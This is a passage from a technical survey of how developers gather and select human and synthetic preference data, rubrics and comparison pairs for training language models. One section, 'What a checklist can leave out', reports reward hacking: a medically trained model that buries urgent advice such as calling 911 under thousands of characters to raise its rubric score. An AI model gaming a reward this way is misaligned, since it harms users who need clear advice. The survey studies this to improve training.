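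The few human examples may have taught the model the conventions of the test more than the task itself. The effect appeared only when those examples came from the same dataset as the test. When Ashok and May tested on a different dataset, performance fell steadily as the synthetic share rose, with no sudden drop at the end. On the CoQA question set, going from 90% to 100% synthetic data cut exact matches from 36% to 14%, but a looser measure, based on whether either answer contains the other, stayed at 58%. GPT-3.5's answers tended to be longer than human ones, and the student had probably learned to write longer answers too.

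Newer results are less favourable to small amounts of human data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared human and model-generated data for classifying text in many languages. The two did equally well up to about 100 examples, and human data did better beyond that. With 400 examples, the gap was up to 10% for languages with little training data and up to 5% for the others.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) fixed the budget instead of the number of examples. They priced a human preference pair at $1.30 and a synthetic one at about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At that ratio, nearly 130 to 1, human examples would be cost-effective on only one of the four datasets in the table.

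Synthetic pairs won or tied at every budget up to $1,000, and most of their benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. Human helpfulness data caught up only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Human summarisation data never caught up, and a small amount of it even made results worse. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of comparisons against reference summaries before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and 52% after 10,000.

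Mixing human and synthetic data did not help either. With a total budget of $13,000, Llama-3.1-8B won 52–56% of summarisation comparisons after training on mixtures, against 59% with human data alone and 72% at its best with synthetic data alone. But Banerjee and colleagues pooled each mixture in one training run. They did not try finishing on the human data, whereas Mallen and Belrose finished on clean labels.

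Better text, rather than who did the labelling, may explain much of the lead, because a modern, already fine-tuned model wrote the synthetic responses and the student models first learned to imitate the chosen ones. A judge model also decided the wins, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

Data classed as human also varied a lot. One source consisted of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made every model worse. The best human source came from annotators who compared assistant responses under written guidelines.

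### Rules that a judge model applies

A written rule can cover more responses than any other human input, because a judge model can apply it to any number of them. Constitutional AI (2022) used one list of principles for all prompts. By 2025, developers were writing rubrics, which are checklists for a single prompt. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extended reinforcement learning from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to open-ended tasks.

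Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria that the response meets / sum of all the weights

Their weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might have one of each:

- asks which blood-pressure tablets the user takes (1.0)
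- warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure (0.7)
- mentions paracetamol as an alternative (0.3)
- does not tell the user to stop taking the tablets (0.9)

An answer that meets everything except the essential criterion gets 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of using expert input to train a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 other prompts from the same set.

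| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Expert answers helped far more as a source of criteria than as text to imitate, and they made up for the lack of physician-written rubrics. The test probably favours rubrics, since it is scored with one. Writing one rule for everything saves the most time but gives the vaguest guidance. In a separate experiment, a generic list of criteria did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what each question needed.

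*Autorubric* (2026) shows that a judge model can reuse a small set of specific criteria on many responses. Experts checked about seven criteria for each of about 320 training prompts. Over 50 training steps, the judge applied them to 12,800 responses, producing about 95,000 verdicts for roughly $12. The average score on held-out prompts rose only from 0.756 to 0.795, and the researchers used those same prompts to pick the best version of the model. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. A 4-billion-parameter model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on held-out prompts and gained 8 to 10 points on two outside tests. They work for Surge AI, which sells such data.

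Good criteria take time to write, as the Mercor writer's long tasks suggest. Surge AI's experts first read several model responses and restate what the user wants. One user asked for help with their Spanish but had fluently summarised an economics article in Spanish, so a rubric that took the request literally would have rewarded lists of beginners' vocabulary. The experts then grade an answer by hand, check that the judge agrees, and edit the answer to see whether the verdict changes as it should. When one criterion prohibited alliteration in poems, the judge flagged "his heart" until the criterion's author defined alliteration.

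None of these rubric experiments had experts spend equal time on rubrics and comparisons, so the argument that rubrics are the best use of an expert's time still depends on how often a judge can reuse them.

### Whether people need to write the rubrics

Model-written rubrics are cheap, and experts tend to rate them nearly as highly as expert-written ones. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts gave generated rubrics for software agents 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and expert-written ones 4.4 to 4.6. The generated rubrics sometimes left out unusual situations, such as a website that blocks automated visitors.

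Those omissions matter more when a judge has to use the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 preference pairs, with criteria that people wrote from the prompt alone. When choosing between the responses in each pair, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human preference 51.5% of the time with no rubric, 54.6% with its own rubric and 82.9% with the human one. Across seven judges, human rubrics beat the judge's own by 22 to 28 points. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap, but two human criteria per prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement to 75%.

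Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that would mislead a judge, such as pairs where the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap on ordinary pairs is probably smaller. Their examples show what the models' rubrics missed. One user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking for the rate, while the model's rubric gave credit for a correct calculation with an invented rate. Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the response to say that this was unrealistic, while the model's rubric listed programming tools that the code should use.

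More recent methods narrow the gap. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) improves generated rubrics by checking which criteria separate good responses from bad ones. The resulting scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's did.

Expert examples can also improve the instructions a model follows when it writes rubrics. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the first generated rubrics scored a model's scientific writing 4.2 points above that of human experts. The researchers then had a model revise the instructions using cases where the rubrics had preferred the model's text. After five rounds, the experts' writing scored 2.8 points higher than the model's on papers not used in the revisions. But the new rubrics wrongly rewarded sections that read like miniature papers.

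### What a checklist can leave out

Training pushes a model towards whatever earns points, so small gaps in a rubric can lead to large faults. In a simple example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a generated rubric checked only whether a response named the right capital, so a response with another factual error still got full marks.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a more dangerous failure. After training on medical rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter model answered one emergency with more than 2,000 characters of other material before telling the user to call 911. Asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case. A doctor reading either answer would have noticed the problem at once, but no criterion in the training rubric penalised burying the advice.

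The model's usual score, on HealthBench's detailed criteria, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria about getting the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A judge model applied both sets of criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help, so length alone did not cause the drop.

Much of the trouble came from adding up the points. In the ibuprofen rubric, an answer that asks which tablets the user takes and avoids the pitfall scores 0.66 even if it does nothing else. An answer that never asks but meets the other three criteria also scores 0.66. The paper's remedy is to group criteria and give a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in it. Grouping the question about tablets with the pitfall would leave the first answer at 0.66 and cut the second to 0.34. Each group also has a clause that cancels its points for a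 serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. Together, the two changes raised the model's score on the main decision from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

Better judges do not solve the problem if they use the same rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three leading models compared a medical model's answers from before and after training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the earlier ones on 78.4% when they did not. Clinicians could help a lot in a few hours by comparing the two sets of answers without seeing the rubric and writing new criteria for whatever bothered them.

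## Choosing which examples people label

After deciding what to ask annotators, a developer still has to choose which prompts and responses to show them. They can draw a random sample or use active learning to look for examples whose labels would improve the current model more.

### The active learning loop

The loop needs a pool of unlabelled examples, a model, and an acquisition rule, which is a formula that ranks the examples by the expected value of labelling them. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, ran a typical loop for preference pairs:

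1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random and have the current model write three responses to each. Three responses make three pairs, so the pool holds 3,000 pairs.
2. Score every pair with the acquisition rule and select 50.
3. Get a preference label for each of the 50.
4. Train the model on the new labels with DPO.
5. Go back to the first step with the updated model.

As the model improves, its old responses stop being typical of what it writes, so it writes new ones in every round. These have no stored labels, so Lin and colleagues used reward models trained on human preferences, instead of people, to label them. Such substitutes are common in this field because hiring annotators for every round of every experiment would be slow and expensive.

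The first batch is usually chosen at random or for variety, because an untrained model is bad at picking which examples to label. After that, small batches allow each choice to be based on the latest model, but every round adds retraining and waiting. In the earlier cost example, four rounds of selection would be worthwhile only if each selected label were as useful as about 1.55 random ones.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

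The simplest acquisition rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the examples whose labels the model finds hardest to predict. If the model gives probability p to one of two labels, its uncertainty in bits is the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With two labels, entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, so the rule selects the examples with p closest to 0.5. For preference pairs, these are the pairs with the smallest gap in reward. With more than two labels, a common alternative is margin sampling, which selects the examples with the smallest difference in probability between the two most likely labels.

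A prediction of 0.5 for a pair of answers can have two different causes. The model may not have learned enough about blood-pressure tablets to tell a safe answer from a dangerous one, and then a label will help. Or both answers may be safe, one brisk and one warm, and people may be evenly split between them, in which case another label teaches the model very little.

An ensemble can help separate these cases. It consists of several models trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the labels. The expected information from a label is:

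expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which member was right.

| Members' predictions | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
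| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Half 0.6, half 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 bits |

A label is more valuable in the second row than in the first, although uncertainty sampling would treat the two rows as equal. In the first row, every member gives each answer a 50% chance, so neither answer would favour one member over another. In the second row, a single label raises the probability that one half of the ensemble is right from 50% to 90%. A label is much less valuable when the members disagree only mildly, as in the third row.

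The formula measures only what the label reveals about the members. If none of them was trained on a question about drug interactions, all may confidently prefer the same dangerous answer, and the pair will score close to zero. Training several full models also takes a lot of compute, so another version instead trains several small scoring layers on top of one shared language model.

Pairs not selected for human labeling can still be used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) uses the model's own predicted label when the model is very confident about a pair. This reduces human labeling, but it also trains the model on its confident mistakes.

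### Optimal design and near ties

Optimal experimental design, a much older branch of statistics, chooses measurements that determine a model's parameters as precisely as possible. To use it for preferences, a developer represents each pair by a list of numbers, z, which is the difference between the features of the two responses. The reward gap is then a weighted sum of those numbers, and the task is to learn the weights. The labelled pairs together give an information matrix:

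M = sum of p(1 − p) z zᵀ over the labelled pairs

Here p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. The uncertainty about the reward gap of any other pair is proportional to:

width(z) = √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z)

G-optimal design minimises the largest width in the pool. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which shrinks the whole range of plausible weights. Both favour pairs unlike those that people have already labelled.

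Zhao and Jun argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that these criteria fit preference learning poorly, because they ignore the size of the estimated gap. Suppose the plausible range for a gap runs from 1 to 5. The range is wide, but the first response is better at every point in it. Zhao and Jun instead select the pair with the most remaining uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the plausible range − |estimated gap|

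This is positive only if the range includes zero, so that either response could still be the better one.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rule based on width alone would select pair 1, whose order is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would select pair 3, which has the smallest estimated gap, though there is little left to learn about it. Zhao and Jun's rule selects pair 2.

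The savings can be large. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d unrelated kinds of pair, where one kind has a small reward gap, ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A width-based rule spreads labels almost evenly, so every kind gets about as many as the hardest one needs. The total number of labels grows as d/ε², compared with d + 1/ε² for their rule. With 100 kinds and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

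However, about half of those 200 labels go to the near tie. With a gap of 0.1, the better response wins only 52.5% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Establishing the winner with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 comparisons, and users would hardly notice if the developer got it wrong. Zhao and Jun count this mistake as heavily as any other in their analysis. A developer should stop labelling a pair once the plausible gap is too small to matter.

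Zhao and Jun tested the rule on existing human labels from Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a simple scoring layer on top of a fixed language model. Over 50 runs, their rule gave more accurate reward models than random choice and four active methods. D-optimal design did well at first and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. When the reward models chose the best of eight new responses, the rule still led on average, but some differences were within the margin of error. It is still unknown how much these gains improve a language model trained with the reward model.

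### Model change and diversity

Other rules estimate how far a label would move the model. Since a surprising label moves it further than an expected one, the developer has to average over the two possible labels before knowing which will arrive. For a preference pair this gives:

expected change = 2p(1 − p) × ‖g(A) − g(B)‖

The gradient g(A) is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to raise the reward of response A, and the bars denote length. The first factor is 0.5 when the model expects an even split and 0.18 when it gives one response a 90% chance. The second factor is small when the responses are nearly identical. A near tie between two such responses therefore scores low, although uncertainty sampling would rank it at the top.

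ActiveDPO combines gradients with optimal design. It selects the pair with the largest value of:

√((g(A) − g(B))ᵀ V⁻¹ (g(A) − g(B)))

The matrix V accumulates the gradient differences of the pairs already selected, so pairs that resemble them score lower. DPO computes its reward from the language model itself, so the selection depends directly on the model being trained. Full gradients would have billions of entries, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each one to 8,192 numbers. They found no further gain from larger sizes. They also scale all gradients to the same norm so that response length doesn't influence the selection.

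ActiveDPO updates V after each selection, without waiting for the label, which helps keep near-duplicates out of a batch. Suppose V starts as the identity matrix and three candidates have gradient differences of length 1. The first two differences point in the same direction, and the third is perpendicular to them. After ActiveDPO selects the first candidate, the second candidate's score falls from 1 to 0.71, while the third's stays at 1.

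Without such a correction, batches can become very redundant. Zhao and Jun built an artificial pool of 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, in which the hard pairs all tested nearly the same thing. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs, so the labels it collected gave little information about the rest. Even with 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs than any other method, including random choice.

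A simpler way to get variety is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of each example. The k-center rule selects examples so that everything in the pool has a selected example nearby, but it may include irrelevant material. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes a Google algorithm that balances variety with usefulness. The algorithm sets a minimum distance, then repeatedly selects the most useful remaining example that is at least that far from those already selected. It repeats this for many distances and keeps the best set.

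The selected set always scores at least half as high as the best possible set on a measure that combines usefulness and variety. On images, this procedure produced more accurate classifiers than random choice, margin sampling or k-center. Those images already had labels, so the goal was to save training time. But a developer could apply the same procedure to unlabelled examples, measuring usefulness with a score such as expected information.

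### Selecting prompts instead of pairs

Some methods rank whole prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, have the model write five responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. They then calculate:

preference variance = average of (σ(r(i) − r(j)) − 0.5)² over all pairs of responses

This variance ranges from 0 to 0.25. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" tends to get similar answers and so a low variance, while "How to hack a computer?" may get both instructions and refusals, and so a higher one. Three responses with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 have a variance of 0.005, compared with 0.174 for rewards of 2, 0 and −2.

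Guo and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is no larger than a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. If the constant is the same for both prompts in the numerical example, this upper bound is about 3.3 times as high for the second. The bound shows that the model learns little from low-variance prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns a lot from high-variance ones.

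This rule is nearly the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because variance is highest when the reward model scores some responses much higher than others. The rule makes sense when the reward model also supplies the labels, as it did in most of the experiments, because its labels are probably more reliable when the gaps between scores are large. It makes less sense for choosing what people label, because they may only confirm what the reward model already predicts.

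Preference variance also requires responses to every prompt in the pool, about 300,000 for a set of 60,000 prompts. DOTA, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, avoids most of this work by selecting questions before the model answers them. It first generates pairs for 3% of the questions and uses them to train an embedding model, so that questions leading to similar pairs get similar embeddings. It then sorts all the questions into clusters, 125 of them for the HH data. When it draws questions from a cluster, the model answers them, a reward model labels the pairs, and DOTA scores each pair by its preference perplexity:

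preference perplexity = log π(rejected response) − log π(chosen response)

A high score means the model is more likely to write the worse response than the better one. The next questions come from the cluster with the highest average score plus a bonus:

cluster score = average preference perplexity + α √(2 ln(total draws) / (draws from this cluster + 1))

The bonus favours clusters that DOTA has rarely tried, and α shrinks as the total number of draws grows. Early draws therefore cover many clusters, while later ones concentrate on those that are hardest for the model.

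Preference perplexity can't rank unlabelled pairs, because calculating it requires knowing which response was chosen. But a developer could label a few pairs from each cluster by hand and then buy more labels in the clusters with a high average score. The score adds up log-probabilities over whole responses, so a long chosen response paired with a short rejected one can score high just because of the difference in length.

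### Decision boundaries and rare categories

Choosing which examples to label can save the most labels when a task comes down to finding one clear boundary. Suppose a model has correctly ordered 1,000 messages from least to most threatening, but a developer doesn't know where a moderation policy's cutoff falls. Labelling the middle message rules out half the possible positions. Repeating this with the messages that remain finds the cutoff with 10 labels, whereas labelling 10 random messages would typically narrow it only to a stretch of about 180 messages.

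In practice, annotators often disagree about messages near the boundary, and one wrong label can send the search into the wrong half. The developer may need to ask several people about each message. If they disagree, the written policy may be unclear, and rewriting one sentence of it could help more than collecting hundreds of labels.

Random sampling is also wasteful for rare categories. If 4 in every 10,000 messages mention self-harm, finding 100 examples at random takes about 250,000 labels. Suppose a rough classifier ranks the messages and 80% of the self-harm cases are in the top 1%. About one in 31 messages in that group is a real case, so finding 100 takes about 3,100 labels.

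The other 20% are harder to find. They may share slang that was missing from the first labelled examples, so the classifier gives them low scores and uncertainty sampling misses them too. A random search of the remaining messages would take more than 12,000 labels per case. Searching for known slang or asking people to write examples would probably take less human effort.

A training set built this way contains a far higher proportion of messages about self-harm than real traffic does. The developer should record each message's chance of selection so that later calculations can correct for this difference.

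### The case for random choice

The main negative result comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compared random selection with a two-step rule during DPO training, using several judges and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule first selects the prompts whose responses vary most, as measured by entropy, and then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO reward. The table compares the paper's results with those of the other language-model experiments, all of which used labels from models.

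| Study | What the method selected | Source of labels | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 50 of 3,000 pairs per round, for summaries and long answers | Reward models trained on human preferences | Higher average reward, but almost no gap by the last round in one setting |
| Guo and colleagues | Half the prompts in UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena | A reward model | Win rate 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher |
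| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 30% of the questions in HH | A reward model | Average on nine benchmarks 2.7 to 3.5 points higher |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and pairs from sets of 10,000 in HH and UltraFeedback | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Win rate lower in 17 of 27 comparisons |

The positive results are mostly small. DOTA's are the strongest, and on Llama-3-8B DOTA also used about 70% less computing to match training on all the questions. More strikingly, Guo and colleagues report that the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance beat the full set, with a win rate of 34.3% against 32.5%. But that comparison doesn't include a random 10%, which might have done just as well. They also describe the labels as human, although GPT-4 produced them.

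Randomly chosen pairs beat selected pairs in all six of Oh and colleagues' comparisons that used GPT-5 models as judges. On UltraFeedback, training on random pairs gave win rates of 53–58% over the model's starting point, compared with 49–52% for selected pairs, which barely improved the model. They suggest that responses from the model in training are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

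Results with weaker judges are harder to interpret. In one run, a model that had learned to return only empty responses still had a win rate above 70%. Selection sometimes prevented such collapses on the harmlessness data. On UltraFeedback, the results depended on the judge. With one reward model as judge, Llama-3.2-3B's average score on tests of general ability fell about 9 points with selection and rose about 1 with random choice. With another, its average fell less than 1 point with selection and about 10 with random choice, while two other models' averages fell more than 9 points with both methods.

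These results count against one acquisition rule more than against active learning as a whole. That rule chooses the pairs with the largest reward gap, which are the pairs the model is already confident about. Lin and colleagues tested an earlier method that uses the same rule, and it did worse than random choice on Llama-2. They suggest that the model is often wrong about these pairs early in training, but later it is usually right and has little to learn from them.

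Oh and colleagues also object that selection lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181. At $4 an hour for the processor, the extra time costs about 19 cents. That matters when a judge model supplies labels for a fraction of a cent, but it is far less than the cost of one human label, so selection would pay for the computing if it saved even one human label per cycle.

Examples chosen for one model may also not suit the next. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different halves of a dataset, then trained each on three sets of preference pairs. The set that worked best for one copy worked worst for the other. They see this as a reason to select examples using the model being trained. But developers often reuse human labels for later models, as Nvidia has done with HelpSteer3. A developer who plans to do this should probably choose a good share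 of the examples at random.

Careful selection may also help less with stronger models. GPT-4o-mini needed only ten clean examples in Mallen and Belrose's experiment, and Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to give more similar results on larger models. But if a strong model's remaining mistakes matter, random labelling wastes more effort. If the model is right 98% of the time, 1,000 random labels will uncover only about 20 errors. Finding more with the same number of labels requires a rule for locating errors, and uncertainty sampling will miss any that the model makes confidently.

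A developer can test a selection rule by using it to choose half of an early batch, choosing the other half at random, training one model on each half, and comparing the two models on held-out examples drawn at random. The test needs a lot of labels because, with 1,000 held-out comparisons, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is about as large as most of the gains in the published experiments.

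## Choosing which two responses to compare

Thirty responses to one prompt make 435 possible pairs, and a developer can usually afford a human label for only one of them. Which pair to choose depends on what the label is for.

If the aim is to find the best response, the developer can use methods from research on dueling bandits, in which a system repeatedly shows people two options and learns from their choices. Many of these methods try to show people as few poor options as possible. That suits a search engine, whose users rely on the results, but an annotator loses nothing by reading a bad answer. The developer may care more about reducing uncertainty over the rewards, or about finding a pair in which one response is clearly better, so that the model can learn from the contrast. These aims often lead to different pairs.

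### Four selection rules on one example

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared rules for each of these aims. The rules need an estimated reward r and an uncertainty u for every response, which can be the average and the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Together they give a plausible range:

low = r − k × u

high = r + k × u

The constant k sets how wide the range is. Suppose k is 1 and a model has written four responses to the ibuprofen question:

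| Response | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful, asks about the tablets | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B: careful, but shorter | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| C: an unusual chart of drug interactions | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| D: breezy, "should be fine" | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The four rules are:

- **InfoMax** aims to reduce uncertainty. It selects the pair with the largest value of σ(high(i) − low(j)) − σ(low(i) − high(j)), which is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible chance that response i wins.
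- **Double Thompson sampling** looks for the best response. It draws a random reward x for each response from its range and takes i = argmax x. It then makes new draws x′ and takes j = argmax x′, repeating this until j differs from i.
- **Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)** looks for a clear gap. It takes i = argmax x as before, but then takes the worst response in the new draws, j = argmin x′.
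- **DeltaUCB** also looks for a gap, but without random draws. It selects the pair with the largest value of σ(high(i) − low(j)), the chance that i wins if i is as good as it plausibly could be and j as bad.

| Pair | Estimated gap | InfoMax value | Chance under double Thompson sampling | Chance under DRTS | DeltaUCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.33 | **94%** | 0% | 0.711 |
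| A and C | 1.5 | 0.54 | 5% | 10% | **0.964** |
| A and D | 2.6 | 0.07 | 0% | **63%** | 0.957 |
| B and C | 1.3 | **0.61** | 1% | 3% | 0.961 |
| B and D | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0% | 22% | 0.953 |
| C and D | 1.1 | 0.59 | 0% | 2% | 0.943 |

Each rule favours a different pair. Double Thompson sampling nearly always compares the two careful answers, because either could be the best. InfoMax picks C because little is known about it, and pairs it with B because B's range is wider than A's. DRTS usually picks A and D, the pair with the widest estimated gap. DeltaUCB favours A and C because C could be even worse than D. If the annotator unexpectedly prefers C, the reward model learns a lot.

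### Choosing before there is a reward model

A new project has no reward estimates, but it can still compare the texts themselves. Jinnai and Honda (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, select responses that are typical of what the model writes but different from each other. Their method, Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO), measures similarity with embeddings. When it selects two responses, it maximises:

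score(i, j) = t(i) + t(j) − λ × similarity(i, j)

Here t(i) measures how typical response i is. It is the sum of response i's similarities to the other responses, divided by the number of responses. The constant λ sets the weight given to variety.

Suppose five of eight responses are careful, two are breezy and one is off topic. Two responses of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, a careful one and a breezy one have a similarity of 0.6, and the off-topic one has a similarity of 0.2 with every other response. With λ at 0, AEPO selects two careful responses that are nearly the same. With λ at 0.5, it selects a careful one and a breezy one, which is probably the most useful comparison. With λ at 1, it selects a careful one and the off-topic one. A developer should look at a few selected pairs before paying anyone to label them, in case λ is too high.

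In an earlier version of the work, *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), Jinnai and Honda drew up to 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model. They used one reward model in place of annotators and others to evaluate the results. On one set of general instructions, DPO on random pairs had a win rate of 57–58% against the starting model. AEPO's win rate was about 60% with λ between 0.5 and 2, but only 55% with λ at 0, so choosing typical responses without regard to variety was worse than choosing at random. When evaluated with a second reward model, AEPO beat random pairs by at most about one percentage point.

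In the same experiment, labelling all 128 responses to every prompt and training on the best and worst gave a win rate of 67%, but took 64 times as many labels as AEPO. With the same number of labels as AEPO, this approach covered only one prompt in 64, and its win rate fell to 53%. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, however, labelling eight responses to each of a quarter of the prompts worked well, so covering more prompts isn't always better.

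### The ActiveUltraFeedback experiment

Melikidze and colleagues ran the largest comparison of selection rules. Thirty open models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. An ensemble of 20 small scoring layers on top of a fixed language model estimated the rewards and uncertainties. For each batch of 64 prompts, a rule selected one pair of responses per prompt, a judge labeled the pairs, and the ensemble trained on the labeled pairs before the next batch.

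A model, Qwen 3 235B, labelled the pairs instead of people. The model scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average won. In a separate check, it agreed with existing human judgements 62.7% of the time.

Melikidze and colleagues then trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs. They trained one copy with DPO and tested it on school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares open-ended answers. They trained the other as a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model picks out the better responses. All scores run from 0 to 1. Before training, the model averaged 0.506 on the first four tests and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

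| Selection rule | Responses to score per prompt | Average score of chosen response | Average gap to rejected response | Mean gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.5 | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four against another of the four | 4 | 4.7 | 0.9 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | 4.9 | 3.3 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 4.5 | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
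| InfoMax | 2 | 3.7 | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.9 | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.7 | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DPO gained far more from pairs with a wide gap in quality. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, as designed, but it paired them with others nearly as good and gained only half as much as random choice. InfoMax mostly selected responses from small, older models, because their quality varies widely from one response to the next. Choosing the best and worst of all 30 responses did no better than DRTS, and human annotators would need at least 43 comparisons per prompt to find that pair.

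In the ranking for reward models, InfoMax moved from last place to fourth, slightly ahead of random choice, and the fixed Qwen pairing moved from first to last.

DRTS and DeltaUCB also needed far fewer labels for DPO. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they beat random choice, best-of-four and the bandit methods, which each used 60,000. At $5 for a human label, 10,000 labels would cost $50,000, compared with $300,000 for 60,000. Generating 30 responses for each of 10,000 prompts would add about 100 hours on one processor, or $400 at $4 an hour. This comparison doesn't count the preference data used to train the ensemble's base model, which was already a strong reward model. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

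Further results make the advantage look smaller. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about half of DRTS's gain. Without it, DRTS still clearly beat random choice, gaining 0.083 compared with 0.036. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average DPO gains fell to 0.114 and 0.101. On RewardBench 2, the averages were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single result for random choice. They had tuned the ensemble separately for DPO and for reward models, which may explain part of that drop. Their evidence that selection helps reward models is therefore weak.

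The training method mattered as much as the selection rule. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, training on random pairs gained 0.166, more than DRTS gained with DPO. DRTS gained 0.181 with SimPO, so selection added little with 60,000 pairs. However, DRTS got close to its best result with far fewer pairs. A developer with plenty of cheap labels might do better to try another training method first.

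The models that write the responses also have to vary in quality. When only the 15 largest models supplied responses, the gain from DRTS with DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017. Using the five largest and five smallest gave a gain of 0.090 and required only a third as many responses as the full set. This may help explain why Oh and colleagues found that pairs with large reward gaps did worse than random ones. Their responses all came from the model in training, and the gaps reflected that model's own estimates, whereas DRTS could pair a very strong model's answer with a very weak one's.

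### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

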